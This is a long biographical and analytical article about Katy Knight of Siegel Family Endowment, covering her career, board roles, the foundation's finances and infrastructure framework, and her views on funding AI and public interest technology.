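# Katy Knight: Leadership of Siegel Family Endowment and Public Views on Technology

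## From Google and Two Sigma to the head of a foundation

Katy Knight is president and executive director of Siegel Family Endowment, a New York foundation that funds work on how technology affects society. She writes and speaks about what should count as infrastructure, how philanthropy should handle artificial intelligence, and how foundations should choose grants. Her views matter outside the foundation largely because of the budget she directs. On 30 November 2026, Siegel Family Endowment (2026) announced $27.9 million in grants to organisations in education, work and community infrastructure. It held about $568 million in assets at the end of 2024, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Siegel Family Endowment Inc*.

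Siegel Family Endowment is a private foundation, which in the United States usually means a charity funded by one person, family or company. It invests that money and makes grants from it, so it doesn't need to raise money from the public. Federal law requires it to pay out roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year and to file a public tax return.

The foundation's founder, David Siegel, has a doctorate in computer science from MIT and co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma in 2001. Two Sigma uses computer models, including machine learning, to trade, and managed about $60 billion when a profile of Siegel, *A “Scientist at Heart,” This Financial Services Billionaire Focuses on Tech*, appeared around the start of 2019. Princeton CITP's *David Siegel ’83* lists him as the current co-chairman of the firm and chairman of the foundation.

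Much of the work the foundation funds belongs to a field called public interest technology. Bridgespan Group's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Knight and her head of grantmaking, Joshua Elder, describes a field whose members include engineers, data scientists, community organisers, ethicists and policymakers who build, govern and adapt technology for the public good. Elder recalls that the early emphasis was on getting technical people into government and nonprofits. Knight sees 2018 as a turning point because Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, brought the scattered groups together that year. Her own connection to the field is older, and she remembers when many people in the industry, apparently including her, thought technology served the public interest more or less automatically.

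### Nonprofits, Google, Two Sigma

Knight told NationSwell (2025), a network for people in social impact work, that her first job, at 14, was as a reading tutor and that she later interned at the same organisation. It was probably READ Alliance, where she tutored in high school, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Katy Knight*. She considered founding a nonprofit and decided there were plenty already. Philanthropy appealed to her more, as a way of investing in other people's ideas, but she found few entry-level jobs in it.

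Knight interrupted her degree at the University of Pennsylvania and worked in real estate for part of her time away. After graduating she joined a small nonprofit, where the pay was too low to live on comfortably. According to Roadtrip Nation's *Katy Knight Highlight*, a short career profile for students, she looked for a second job and found one in marketing, which led her to Google.

In the *Black History Month Spotlight* (2023) from Pursuit, a job-training nonprofit, Knight says she spent four years at Google, mostly in public affairs. Her undated biography on CSforALL's *Board* page also lists community relations. This work put her in contact with the local groups she would later fund. Jukay Hsu, who runs Pursuit, first met her in this period, when Google was one of the nonprofit's largest backers.

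Knight told Roadtrip Nation that working at Google had taught her that "tech is power", and that she left in a leap of faith to get into philanthropy. She told NationSwell that she then took a job leading corporate social responsibility at Two Sigma (her biographies call it community engagement). There she got to know David Siegel, who she said "was starting a foundation".

Siegel Family Endowment's *Our History* traces the organisation to 2007, when it was the Siegel Charitable Foundation. It took its present name and gained tax-exempt status in 2011, began making grants in 2012, and hired its first executive director in 2015. When Knight joined in January 2017, the foundation was already operating but still modest in size. Inside Philanthropy's *David Siegel* puts its grants for that year at $7.9 million.

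### When she took over

As deputy executive director, Knight ran daily operations and guided grantmaking strategy, according to Siegel Family Endowment's undated notice of her promotion. Most sources, including the foundation's own timeline and the World Economic Forum's *Katy Knight*, date the promotion to 2019.

The month of Knight's appointment is less certain. Her predecessor, Jessica Traynor, was still in the job on 15 October 2018, when she gave an interview for a teaching case, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen's *Siegel Family Endowment* (2018). InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors from a conservative standpoint, dates the appointment to June 2019, citing Knight's LinkedIn page, but it also gives January 2019 as the date she joined the foundation, which is two years too late. The profile of David Siegel quoted above, which has 7 January 2019 in its web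 address, already calls her executive director. A handover around the start of 2019 fits this evidence better than one in June.

The title "president" predates Knight. When Siegel Family Endowment announced a partnership in October 2018, it described Traynor as "President and Executive Director". Knight's appointment notice calls her only executive director. The foundation's *News* page still used that shorter title in June 2021, but the tax return for 2020 lists her as "E.D./President", and by January 2022 the introduction to an interview excerpted by Giving Compass gave both titles. She may have held both from the beginning, with the foundation slow to use them in public, or she may have been promoted separately during 2020 or 2021.

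The board asked Knight to expand the foundation's research and develop its work on public policy. The foundation added an in-house research team in 2021 and nearly doubled its staff in 2022.

### Board seats, and where they overlap with grants

Knight's biographies differ on her outside roles, partly because they were written at different times and partly because most list only some of them. The ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, lists six seats: READ Alliance, the Center for an Urban Future, CSforALL, Pursuit, the Regional Plan Association and Teaching Lab. Pursuit's February 2023 profile also lists six, with the Brearley Alumnae Board in place of Teaching Lab. The World Economic Forum page, which has a 2026 copyright line, lists the same seats as the conference except READ Alliance. She therefore probably holds five seats now, although CSforALL has since shut down and restarted.

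The conference's list of six includes READ Alliance, which combines literacy tutoring with jobs for young people. Knight served on its advisory council before joining its board. The list also includes the Regional Plan Association, which works on the economy, environment and quality of life of the New York metropolitan area, and the Center for an Urban Future, a New York policy research group. Knight was on the association's board by January 2022 and the center's by February 2023. According to the association's undated biography of her, she previously served on a community board in Queens, a neighbourhood body that advises the city government. Teaching Lab, which trains teachers, is on the conference's list but not on the one Pursuit published in February 2023, so she probably joined its board later.

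Pursuit and CSforALL need more attention, because both have received money from the foundation that Knight runs.

Pursuit, which began as the Coalition for Queens, trains adults in need for their first technology jobs. By February 2023 Knight had been on its board for several years and was its governance chair. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Katy Knight Joins Pursuit’s Board of Directors*, Hsu calls the foundation one of Pursuit's most generous donors and credits it with critical funding for the Pursuit Bond. The bond is meant to pay for training without relying only on government and charitable money, and Knight hopes that cities and states will one day finance workforce programmes with local bonds, as they do schools and roads. Pursuit was also among the 28 grantees that Siegel Family Endowment (2024) named in August 2024.

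CSforALL promotes computer science teaching in American schools. Siegel Family Endowment's *Reflecting on Five Years of Partnership* explains that it coordinates districts, funders and researchers but does not write curricula or teach pupils itself. Arrillaga-Andreessen reports that under a 2018 arrangement, CSforALL's staff became employees of the foundation, which also supplied office space and took a seat on the nonprofit's board and executive committee. CSforALL remained legally independent. Knight later sat on its board, at one point as vice chair.

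CSforALL was also on the August 2024 grant list. Four months later, it told its members that it would stop operating on 31 December so that its board could rethink its mission, according to *CSforAll to cease operations on Dec 31, 2024* (2024), a notice to computer science teachers in Washington State. It has since resumed some work. CSforALL's *Unlocking a Bold New Chapter* describes the closure as a pause, and its *250+ CEOs come together to support Computer Science and AI* sets out a joint campaign with Code.org, another computer science education nonprofit. The World Economic Forum still lists Knight's seat, but it is unclear whether she kept it throughout these changes.

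Overlaps like these are common in philanthropy and not improper in themselves. A funder with a board seat learns more about a grantee than it would from reports, and in the case of CSforALL the seat was a term of the deal. But a director owes loyalty to the organisation whose board she sits on, and that organisation has an interest in the grants her foundation's staff recommend. The foundation has itself disclosed both board roles and both grants, but it has not said in its public statements about Pursuit and CSforALL whether Knight steps aside when their grants come up. No organisation from her other board roles was on the August 2024 list, which covers a single round.

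She also belongs to the Forbes Nonprofit Council, an invitation-only group for chief executives. Membership lets her publish on Forbes.com, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Katy Knight accepted into Forbes Nonprofit Council*. Some of her arguments about AI appeared there.

### The foundation's money and its ties to Two Sigma

The foundation received $5 million in contributions in 2011 and $43 million in 2012. After that, ProPublica's figures show almost no new contributions apart from $3.4 million in 2021 and $2.2 million in 2022, and most of the income is dividends. InfluenceWatch writes that David Siegel continues to fund the foundation from his personal wealth. These figures only weakly support that claim, but they are incomplete. ProPublica has no extracted figures for 2016 to 2018, and the foundation's assets more than doubled between the end of 2015 and the end of 2019.

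The years since Knight took over are better covered. The last column of the table below shows an outside company that appears each year in the list of officers' and key employees' pay.

| Year | Assets at year end | Charitable disbursements | Company in the pay list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $369.1 million | $21.1 million | No data |
| 2020 | $382.7 million | $25.5 million | Two Sigma Investments LP, $348,860 |
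| 2021 | $415.5 million | $27.8 million | Two Sigma Investments LP, $504,147 |
| 2022 | $459.8 million | $29.4 million | Two Sigma Investments LP, $937,034 |
| 2023 | $500.2 million | $32.2 million | Anzu Enterprises LLC, $550,500 |
| 2024 | $568.1 million | $33.1 million | Anzu Enterprises LLC, $561,000 |

Disbursements include the cost of running the charitable work. Grants alone came to $27.8 million in 2024, according to Grantable, a database built from tax filings. The November 2026 announcement about equals that total. With the $14 million that Siegel Family Endowment (2026) announced in May, the two rounds reach $41.9 million, about 50% more than the 2024 total. Giving may have jumped, but some of the new grants may also run for several years, in which case yearly payments will rise by less.

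InfluenceWatch claims that Two Sigma receives over $500,000 a year to manage the foundation. ProPublica's data confirm payments to the firm, but the amount matches only 2021. Payments were lower in 2020 and much higher in 2022, and from 2023 the data list Anzu Enterprises instead of Two Sigma. The data do not give a purpose for either company's payments, identify Anzu's owner, or show who invests the endowment. Granted AI, an automated guide for grant seekers, attributes the investment returns to Two Sigma's management but cites no source.

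A payroll arrangement looks likelier than an investment fee. The sums are listed among salaries, each with a smaller amount, between about $17,000 and $27,000, in the column for other compensation. Knight is listed at 50 hours a week in the 2024 return but with no direct pay in any year from 2020 to 2024, so part or all of the money could be her salary, paid through another employer. This is an inference that the full returns or the foundation would have to confirm. Siviq's *TWO SIGMA INVESTMENTS LP*, another compilation of filings, also shows the firm listed this way in the returns of the Overdeck Family Foundation, the charity of Two Sigma's other co-founder, John Overdeck, with $649,881 in 2022 and $77,218 in 2024.

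## The case for a wider definition of infrastructure, from 2020

Knight first gained public attention for the idea that infrastructure means more than roads, bridges and pipes. She and a colleague, Laura Maher, led the work on Siegel Family Endowment's *Infrastructure* (2020), a white paper addressed to governments, funders and community groups. In its opening letter, Knight and David Siegel write that the project began with their shared enthusiasm for the New York subway and that about two years of research followed. Siegel Family Endowment (2020) released the paper on 7 October, when the pandemic had moved much work and schooling online.

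The foundation divides infrastructure into physical, digital and social parts. Physical infrastructure is the built environment, including roads, parks, train lines, sewers and electrical grids. Digital infrastructure covers hardware, software, data and the cables, towers and satellites that carry data, and increasingly the services everyone relies on, such as search engines. Social infrastructure is the communities, organisations and public spaces that shape how people connect, such as libraries, schools, sidewalks and faith centres.

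The foundation uses the term "multidimensional infrastructure" for treating these parts as interdependent, so that anyone making a decision about one must consider the other two "in equal measure". The paper's examples suggest a looser rule, which is to check early whether a project will fail or do harm because of something its planners ignored. Taken literally, "in equal measure" would require a city replacing a sewer to think as hard about software and neighbourhood groups as about pipes.

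One example is a highway through Poughkeepsie, New York. It moved drivers efficiently, but its builders razed homes and businesses and cut the waterfront off from the rest of the city. Michael Murphy, an architect who grew up there, says the city centre emptied out as a result. Another example comes from Tom Wright, who runs the Regional Plan Association. He cites research that found the most deaths from Superstorm Sandy in 2012 in places where people were isolated and had no social networks to rely on. That finding is a correlation, and the white paper doesn't explain how the researchers separated the effect of social ties from the effects of age, income or housing.

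The foundation also wants governments to count maintenance costs and slow, indirect benefits when they calculate the return on public spending. Knight went further in Streetsblog California's *Talking Headways Podcast* (2020), proposing extra weight for benefits to underserved people. If a planner counted those benefits double, for example, a broadband line serving 50 underserved households would score the same as one serving 100 other households. She didn't suggest a weight, and the scores would depend heavily on who chose it.

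### Schools as an example

In June, Knight (2022) wrote in The 74, an education news site, about what communities lost when schools closed during the pandemic. Working parents lost child care, students who used school libraries to get online lost that access, and local groups lost the halls where they met. Siegel Family Endowment's *Schools as Community Infrastructure* (2022), published in September, developed the argument through case studies.

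The most complete example is Burlington, Kansas, a city of about 2,600 people. In the early 1990s its school district had only three schools and too few students to offer many specialised courses. Doug Vander Linden, who ran the district's education technology, wanted to bring in classes from other districts by video. A fibre network would have cost well over $1 million, so he looked for other institutions that could use one. The resulting network, CoffeyCAN, connects three school districts, six public libraries, a hospital and county government buildings. The school districts pay half the cost and the county pays the rest.

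The physical part of this system is the buildings, the digital part is the fibre, students' devices and teaching software, and the social part is the agreement among the members. CoffeyCAN can't levy taxes, so each institution has to keep funding it from its own budget, and will do so only while it sees the value. Teachers also meet through a programme called Cadre to test new tools and show one another what works.

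When schools closed in March 2020, Burlington's students already had devices and knew the software, but about 30 percent of them had no internet at home. The district worked with its CoffeyCAN partners to set up hotspots in libraries, parks and other public places. A fibre network alone would not have reached those students.

The Burlington case supports the claim that the three parts depend on one another. It is weaker evidence that communities need the foundation's framework, since Vander Linden and his partners managed without it decades earlier. The foundation admits that it is far from the first to link schools and communities. *A Review of the Community Schools Model* dates the idea of the school as a "social center" to the early 20th century. The Burlington case study describes what people could do with the network but does not measure whether students learned more.

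Siegel Family Endowment (2022) promoted the case studies as showing the approach's "proven impact", which is too strong. One of them concerns a project in Oakland, California, that had not yet built a prototype, and according to the paper, it was too soon to judge which parts of that project would matter.

The foundation's addition to the older idea is mostly an argument about funding. A school wing with its own public entrance could serve as a meeting place after hours, and libraries or parks departments could share costs with schools. Foundations would pay for the first trials, accepting that some would fail, and governments would take over what worked. This is what Knight means when she calls philanthropy "society's risk capital".

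### Taking the idea to other funders

A week after the 2020 release, Siegel Family Endowment published *Katy Knight and Sal Khan on Infrastructure, the Digital Divide, and More* (2020), a summary of Knight's appearance on the Khan Academy founder's online show. She told Khan that child care and shared workspaces help people take part in the economy just as roads and broadband do. She also defined social infrastructure as relationships, networks and "interpersonal resources", whereas the white paper had mostly listed institutions and places. The difference matters to a funder because a foundation can pay for a library but can't ensure that friendships form in it. The 2022 schools paper used the definition based on relationships.

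Knight made the argument to her peers in *Philanthropy Needs to Rethink How It Supports Efforts* (2021), published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The U.S. House was about to vote on a $1 trillion plan for physical infrastructure and was considering a separate social policy bill. Knight urged foundations to use the moment to promote a definition of infrastructure that covered both kinds of work. She made the same case to Lauren Brathwaite of Philanthropy News Digest, a trade publication, calling the old definition "outdated" and adding broadband, satellites, data, libraries and parks to the list.

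Her most ambitious example in the Chronicle was a pilot project in Poughkeepsie that her own foundation had helped fund. Uncharted Power (2020), the New York start-up running the pilot, announced $1.8 million for it from Siegel and the Community Foundations of the Hudson Valley. The company makes modular paving panels that can carry power lines, internet cables and sensors. The white paper had presented it as a model two weeks earlier without mentioning the foundation's support, but Knight disclosed the funding in her article.

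By September 2021 the company had replaced sidewalks in one district, a first phase that CBS News' *How Uncharted Power is exploring the future of "smart" cities* also covered. The pilot shows that the foundation was willing to back a risky idea, but Knight's article gives little evidence of whether the idea worked, with no figures for power delivered, homes connected or money saved.

Knight told NationSwell in 2025 that the infrastructure approach was gaining support among other funders. There is some evidence of this. Aspen Digital's *Building the Infrastructure of Tomorrow* (2022), a guide for state and local officials, builds directly on the 2020 paper, though it had the foundation's financial support. The Walton Family Foundation's decision to put its name to a joint competition, described below, is better evidence.

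### Broadband, capital and place

In the same interview, Knight named two problems she would most like to solve. One is access to reliable high-speed internet. She says this is often a "last 200 feet" problem, where the cable runs along the main road but nobody has brought it into the subdivision.

This describes some places well, but the statistics in Siegel Family Endowment's 2020 paper point to other obstacles too. Federal data showed that 98 percent of urban Americans could get a fast connection, but a Pew survey found that only 75 percent of urban residents had broadband. Price, devices and skills probably explain more of that gap than missing cable does. In rural areas only 69 percent could get a fast connection, and for some of the rest the missing stretch was surely longer than 200 feet. These figures predate the pandemic, so they are better evidence of the kinds of problem than of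 their present size.

The other problem is the concentration of investment capital. Knight says most venture capital goes to a few markets, and she has asked her staff to imagine a map of the United States on which opportunity isn't confined to the coasts. She gave no figures. The closest figure in the white paper is that 25 cities accounted for more than two-thirds of American job growth over about a decade.

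Her remedy is to build new economic hubs around the country. The white paper's model is White River Junction, Vermont, a town of about 2,000 people that got broadband early because companies laid cable beside its railway lines. Architect Matt Bucy bought a disused bakery there in 2000 and turned it into workspace. Two decades later, it housed more than 40 artists, gig workers and businesses. The Center on Rural Innovation, a nonprofit that the foundation works with, tries to help other towns do something similar, and its fund invests in rural technology start-ups.

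The white paper describes several such towns, all of them hopeful cases. It doesn't compare them with towns that installed fast internet and saw little change, so a reader can't tell how often the approach works. The foundation couldn't redirect much capital by itself on its present budget, but it can pay for examples that larger investors might copy.

Knight says solutions have to fit the place, and her foundation has consulted its rural grantees as well as funding them. In Atlanta it has supported computer science teaching in schools. Siegel Family Endowment (2023) also studied a project in the city's Douglass Cluster, where the nonprofit initiative Reimagine America's Schools was using school redesign to start reinvestment in the wider neighbourhood. When Knight spoke to NationSwell, the foundation had only recently begun exploring work and education projects in Birmingham, Alabama, so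 it was too early to judge them.

### The Learning Landscapes Challenge

Siegel Family Endowment and the Walton Family Foundation tested the idea most clearly in early 2024, when they opened a $2.2 million competition. Siegel's *Announcing the $2.2M Learning Landscapes Challenge* invited teams to combine physical, digital and social infrastructure for school-age children.

Luminary Labs, which ran the contest, reports 270 entries in *Building the future of K-12 education*. The organisers chose 40 semifinalists, who received seed money and 14 weeks of online coaching. Five finalists then received $200,000 each and six more months of help, and two winners received another $500,000 each. Those larger awards total $2 million, so if the whole $2.2 million was prize money, the semifinalists got about $5,000 each.

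Joshua Elder, the foundation's head of grantmaking, explains the choice of a contest in Siegel Family Endowment's *Lessons in Innovation, Partnership, and Risk*. He says ordinary grants often go to safe, proven ideas even when funders describe the money as risk capital, a phrase his own foundation often uses.

Knight described the contest's purpose differently from the launch announcement. She told NationSwell that it asked which existing efforts could grow with better infrastructure, "instead of asking for new education ideas". The announcement called for new ideas and said the contest was not for "prefab" ones. One of the winning projects fits her description better.

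That winner was New Visions for Public Schools, a nonprofit that supplies the data system for a New York City programme for students living in shelters. A "Caring Adult" at each student's school checks in regularly and records what the family needs, and city agencies use the system to coordinate their help. The digital and social parts are easy to see, but the physical part is limited mainly to using existing schools as a base. The other winner, Xchange Chicago, combines a technology workspace on a school campus with local apprenticeships in IT.

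New Visions reports less chronic absenteeism and better academic results among participating students, but gives no figures. The programme had started as a two-year pilot in the Bronx, and New Visions announced these results a week after the final event, so the $500,000 prize can't have produced them. Luminary Labs adds that all five finalists now serve students and are moving towards full operation, which shows that the teams kept working after the contest. Finding out whether children are better off as a result would take attendance and achievement data, with a comparison group.

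### What the definition leaves out

A definition this wide may not help a foundation that turns down most requests decide which ones to fund. This objection comes from comparing the foundation's own statements, not from a published critic. Knight has counted child care, shared workspaces and relationships as infrastructure, and she told Streetsblog that governance is infrastructure too. It is hard to think of a worthwhile social programme that couldn't qualify.

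Elder calls the breadth of the competition's theme "a double-edged sword". The theme drew a wide range of ideas, but many teams were strong on one or two of its three parts and struggled to combine them all. Judges from different fields needed considerable help to apply the concept consistently.

The best reply comes from Josh Greenberg of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, in the 2020 white paper. He would count something as infrastructure when many other essential things depend on it. He calls these "inbound dependencies", and the more of them something has, the more critical it is. Roads qualify because businesses need them to move goods, and child care qualifies because parents need it to work. Open-source software, which Knight later took up as a neglected kind of infrastructure, easily qualifies. A single after-school club probably doesn't, however good it is.

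Greenberg's test improves on a loose label by producing a ranking, but it doesn't set a cut-off, and someone still has to decide which things are essential in the first place. It also measures importance, while a foundation of this size needs to know where its money would make a difference. The electrical grid would score near the top, but the roughly $33 million a year that the foundation spends would barely affect it.

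In practice the foundation uses other criteria to limit what it funds. Siegel Family Endowment's *Infrastructure* page, which describes its current funding, lists two areas of interest. One is civic knowledge, meaning the shared information and trusted relationships that people need to take part in public life. The other is the development and governance of AI and other emerging technologies. Each has a guiding question that a grant should help to answer. These choices are reasonable, but they don't follow from the three-part definition, which applies equally well to a programme of sewer repairs. The definition is more useful after a funder has picked a project, when it can help the funder find what the planners have forgotten.

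## Techno-pragmatism and the funding of AI, 2024 to 2026

Knight describes herself as a techno-pragmatist. Siegel Family Endowment's *Big Ideas* page defines this as a view that "recognizes the ubiquity and possibility of technology while acknowledging its limitations", along with the limitations of the industry that makes it. Few people would disagree with that definition, but the essay behind it, *Optimist?*, is more specific. Knight wrote it in July 2024 for ImpactAlpha, a news site that covers impact investing (investment for social benefit as well as profit).

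### The 2024 essay

Knight starts with the people who build technology. Women led the early programming profession, when many saw the work as routine. As software became more powerful and lucrative, pay rose and the industry gradually pushed women out. Racism kept out people of colour throughout. She argues that the builders are still too alike and that the gap in knowledge between them and everyone else keeps widening. American companies spend $700 billion a year on consultants to help them understand, buy and maintain their technology. The result is a "mystique" that makes technology look too difficult for ordinary people to question.

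She then discusses the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says that for any real-world problem "we can invent technology that will solve it." In her view, the mystique and the optimism are linked because both cast the technologist as a wizard who solves problems for people instead of with them. She proposes starting from the needs of a particular community, which may call for a new technology, a better use of an old one, or no technology at all.

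In philosophy, pragmatism means judging an idea by its practical consequences. Knight draws on this idea when she favours builders who know the problem firsthand. Code the Dream, for example, pairs software developers with farmworkers, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, writes data licences to suit the people it serves. She also wants far more people to learn computing and mathematics, even though tools such as OpenAI's Codex can now write code from plain English.

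Knight asks foundations to pay for pilots, new kinds of incubators and independent research on how technology affects people. She asks investors to back companies that earn money while serving the public, and says several funds are proving that this works, although she doesn't report their returns.

Knight's case against optimism is weaker than it looks, because her claim that not every problem calls for a new invention is compatible with the manifesto's claims about what technology can do. A town might be able to build an app for lonely residents and still do better to keep its library open late. Her disagreement with the manifesto is about priorities, and there she has a good point. But all the organisations she praises build technology or support people who do, so the essay gives no example in which the pragmatic choice was not to build it. The essay also doesn't discuss pessimism, which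 it mentions only in its title.

In February 2024, Siegel Family Endowment posted a panel discussion with Knight that was meant to get past AI "hype and doomism". That December, in the opening letter of its *2024 Year in Review* (2024), the foundation rejected a "gloom vs. doom" narrative, although both terms describe pessimism. It also argued that technology is never neutral, because its makers build in assumptions about what matters, and called on readers to be "unreasonable", a reference to a line by George Bernard Shaw. That appeal is in some tension with Knight's call for pragmatism five months earlier, though a funder can be practical about tools and still be ambitious about who controls them.

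The approach is clearest in education. The 74's *Q&A* (2024) reported that by November 2024 Knight had spent about 18 months looking for good education technology, much of it AI-powered, and called her targets "deeply unsexy things". The foundation's examples are attendance monitoring, budget tracking and messages to parents. It also backs Quill.org, which uses generative AI to comment on students' writing and works with teachers to improve the comments. Techno-pragmatism suits these products because schools can say what they need and check whether the software helps. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which companies release to millions of people before anyone has identified a problem for it to solve.

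### Bringing other funders in

Knight was discussing AI with other funders before she published the essay. On 10 July 2023 she joined an online panel hosted by Arabella Advisors (2023), a consultancy for donors, with speakers from Mozilla and the Ford Foundation. Arabella Advisors' *Four Takeaways from “Philanthropy’s Role in the Development of AI”* reports the panel's conclusions jointly, so they can't be attributed to her individually. The boldest was that foundations should support public alternatives to corporate AI, as they once helped to fund public broadcasting. Another was that donors don't have to act alone, which also promoted Arabella's services.

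The foundation then started its own gathering, Tech Together. The first, held at Cornell Tech in New York around the United Nations meetings of September 2024, drew more than 200 funders, investors and others, according to Siegel Family Endowment (2024). Knight moderated a panel on how to finance responsible technology at each stage of investment. In November she wrote in Forbes about how public interest technology could survive changes of administration.

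The 2025 event was more of a workshop. Participants took a trend such as self-driving cars and worked out its indirect effects, from insurance premiums to the supply of donor organs. In one session, four specialists in AI governance spoke as if looking back from 2040. Knight discussed the stories that shape technology with Ellie Bertani of the GitLab Foundation and Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Tech Together 2025* (2025), all three argued that civil society needs its own alternatives to Big Tech's talk of speed and inevitability. Neither summary names a grant or investment that followed.

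### Humanity AI

The largest joint effort began on 14 October 2025, when ten funders launched Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. The members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and Siegel. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing developers' control over how AI evolves.

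The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas for grants: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member makes its own grants in at least one of these areas, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a separate pooled fund.

Siegel Family Endowment put in $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the headline sum and about 3 percent of the foundation's charitable spending in 2024. Its share may be larger, because it also promised related grants that could count towards the total. It says it had already given more than $10 million to groups working on technology and AI. In the same announcement, it calls AI "neither poison nor panacea" and lists three priorities for the coalition: widening the group of people who make decisions about AI, supporting organisations that give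 the public a voice, and creating shared resources such as datasets and computing power.

Knight said the foundation was joining the advisory board because AI is changing the systems that determine who gets good jobs, education and essential services. She has remained focused on who benefits and who decides.

On 12 May 2026 the coalition announced its first pooled grants, $8 million for 12 organisations, and set aside another $10 million for an open call. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* lists grantees including the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which work on policy, and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. Most of the work is research, organising, reporting and advice. The description doesn't mention shared computing power, the most expensive of the coalition's aims, and $8 million wouldn't have bought much of it.

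In that announcement Knight called AI's future "a democratic challenge" rather than a technical problem for engineers to solve. In support, the foundation cites survey results showing that half of American adults feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and that 55 percent want more control over how it affects them. It concludes that people are rejecting the balance of power, not AI itself. The 55 percent figure gives this some support, but people who want more control may also want much less AI, and the survey results don't show what they would choose if they had that control.

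### "We will lose"

On a video call for investors in February 2026, Knight said philanthropy can't compete with Big Tech on money: "We will lose." ImpactAlpha's account of the call, *(Human) agents of impact are shaping the algorithm for ‘good AI’*, places her between "the doomers and the zoomers".

Knight's own figures support her. In her year-end essay *The Quiet Work Shaping Tomorrow*, Knight (2025) put venture investment in AI start-ups at $192.7 billion for 2025, more than half of all venture capital worldwide. That is roughly 1,900 times the average of $100 million a year pledged by Humanity AI, and it excludes what the largest technology companies spend themselves.

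Her alternative is vaguer. She wants connections between Big Tech and the people who use AI for social good, and she wants funders to build on their existing work on jobs, prosperity and the environment. Chris Jurgens of Omidyar Network was more specific on the same call, saying that Omidyar was preparing a fund for companies that audit algorithms and detect deepfakes and other fraud. That is a plausible niche for a small investor, since an auditor doesn't need to spend as much as the company it audits.

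Knight's foundation supports the coverage in which these remarks appeared. It announced the partnership on 18 February 2026, and ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm*, a feature from the same week, discloses it. ImpactAlpha's flattering description of Knight as the sensible middle is therefore not independent. Her 2024 essay appeared on the site 19 months before the announcement.

If foundations can't match the industry's spending, they need good evidence that smaller projects work. Knight's year-end essay offers some from MyFriendBen, a Code the Dream tool in 16 languages that checks whether people in North Carolina qualify for public benefits. It takes about six minutes and identifies around $2,500 a month in savings. A pragmatist would also want to know how many users received the money. As evidence for the Center on Rural Innovation's work, Knight cites a finding that new businesses grew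 much faster in rural counties with high broadband use than in those with low use. But the finding doesn't compare counties that worked with the center to those that didn't, and thriving places may adopt broadband sooner.

Knight also complains that most AI investment goes to consumer and business applications instead of science. She prefers projects like Open Athena, which places engineers and computing power in university laboratories. She separates the two too sharply, because scientists also use the general-purpose models that power consumer chatbots.

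Some critics of the industry would find Knight's approach too accommodating. Dave Karpf, in *A reply to Noah Smith*, also endorses "tech-pragmatism", but he treats Marc Andreessen's optimism as a political project to shield investors from democratic accountability. He wants people to oppose it and wants penalties heavy enough to deter companies from doing harm. In a passage that Pixel Envy's *Technological Optimism and Technological Pragmatism* quotes, he adds that optimism shuts out the practical questions people should ask. Karpf is answering the economics writer Noah Smith, not Knight, and he and Knight agree about Andreessen's manifesto but differ on the remedy.

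Knight told the February call that "we have the agency to choose what we adopt and what we don't adopt." A foundation buying software has that choice, but people have much less of it when their employer monitors staff with AI or their bank uses it to turn down loans. They need rules and ways to enforce them. Knight has addressed this need, if at all, through grants. Through Humanity AI, her foundation helps fund groups that press for regulation, which goes further than her language about choice. She also recommends Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, as essential reading on the industry's power.

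### Advice to other foundations

Knight discussed AI as a question for funders most fully in an August 2026 interview with Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits and donors. She places AI at the end of a history running from the open-source community and Google's "Don't Be Evil" years to the organised field of 2018 and after. She took an invitation to the White House in 2021 as a sign that the field had gained recognition, and says its members would no longer fit in one room.

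Other sources broadly support her timeline. Andreen Soley (2023), in *Welcome Address*, recalled that public interest technology was "a nascent idea" when she joined the think tank New America in 2018. But foundations had begun to work together earlier. According to a slide report by Freedman Consulting, the NetGain Partnership, a group of funders concerned with holding technology to account, dates to 2015.

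When generative AI became popular, people asked Knight whether it needed a new field called "public interest AI". Her reaction was "absolutely not." She argues that AI is a technology and that a field for technology in the public interest already exists. She thinks funders should separate the questions that need technical expertise from the larger ones about what kind of society people want. This position is more careful than her statement in May, which left little room for engineers. Later in the interview she praises "public interest AI projects", such as Alpha Chat, an early chatbot from Current AI built entirely from open-source parts. This is consistent with her argument, since the existing field can include AI projects without being renamed after them.

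Knight advises funders to work out what AI is before they write a strategy for it. A handful of companies that make large language models increasingly define the term, and she doesn't think foundations should simply adopt their definition. The advice is sound, but following it takes time, and Lowell Weiss, in *AI Deserves CEO-Level Attention Now*, wants foundation leaders to engage with AI policy quickly. Tracy McFerrin (2026), in *When Is AI in the Public’s Interest?*, is closer to Knight, warning that claims about AI go beyond the evidence and that many people making them gain from its adoption. Neither Weiss nor McFerrin is responding to Knight.

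Knight says her team is still debating when to hurry. Her own test is to slow down when a chatbot makes her feel like a genius. Joshua Elder, the foundation's head of grantmaking, gives a more usable rule in the same interview: a funder should be able to explain why it is moving quickly or waiting. He also wants foundations to build and experiment with the technology themselves.

Knight also draws a lesson from open-source software. Foundations helped support the communities that built much of the internet's infrastructure, but companies and donors then gradually withdrew their support. Money was needed largely to pay the maintainers who keep dull but essential projects running. She says AI now puts heavy strain on that infrastructure and that funders should commit to it for the long term.

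David Siegel drew a different lesson in Fortune in July, arguing that AI itself should stay open so that future knowledge remains accessible, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *OpEd*. Knight's position is easier to defend because paying maintainers carries little risk, whereas a developer who publishes a powerful model can't take it back if people use it to cause harm.

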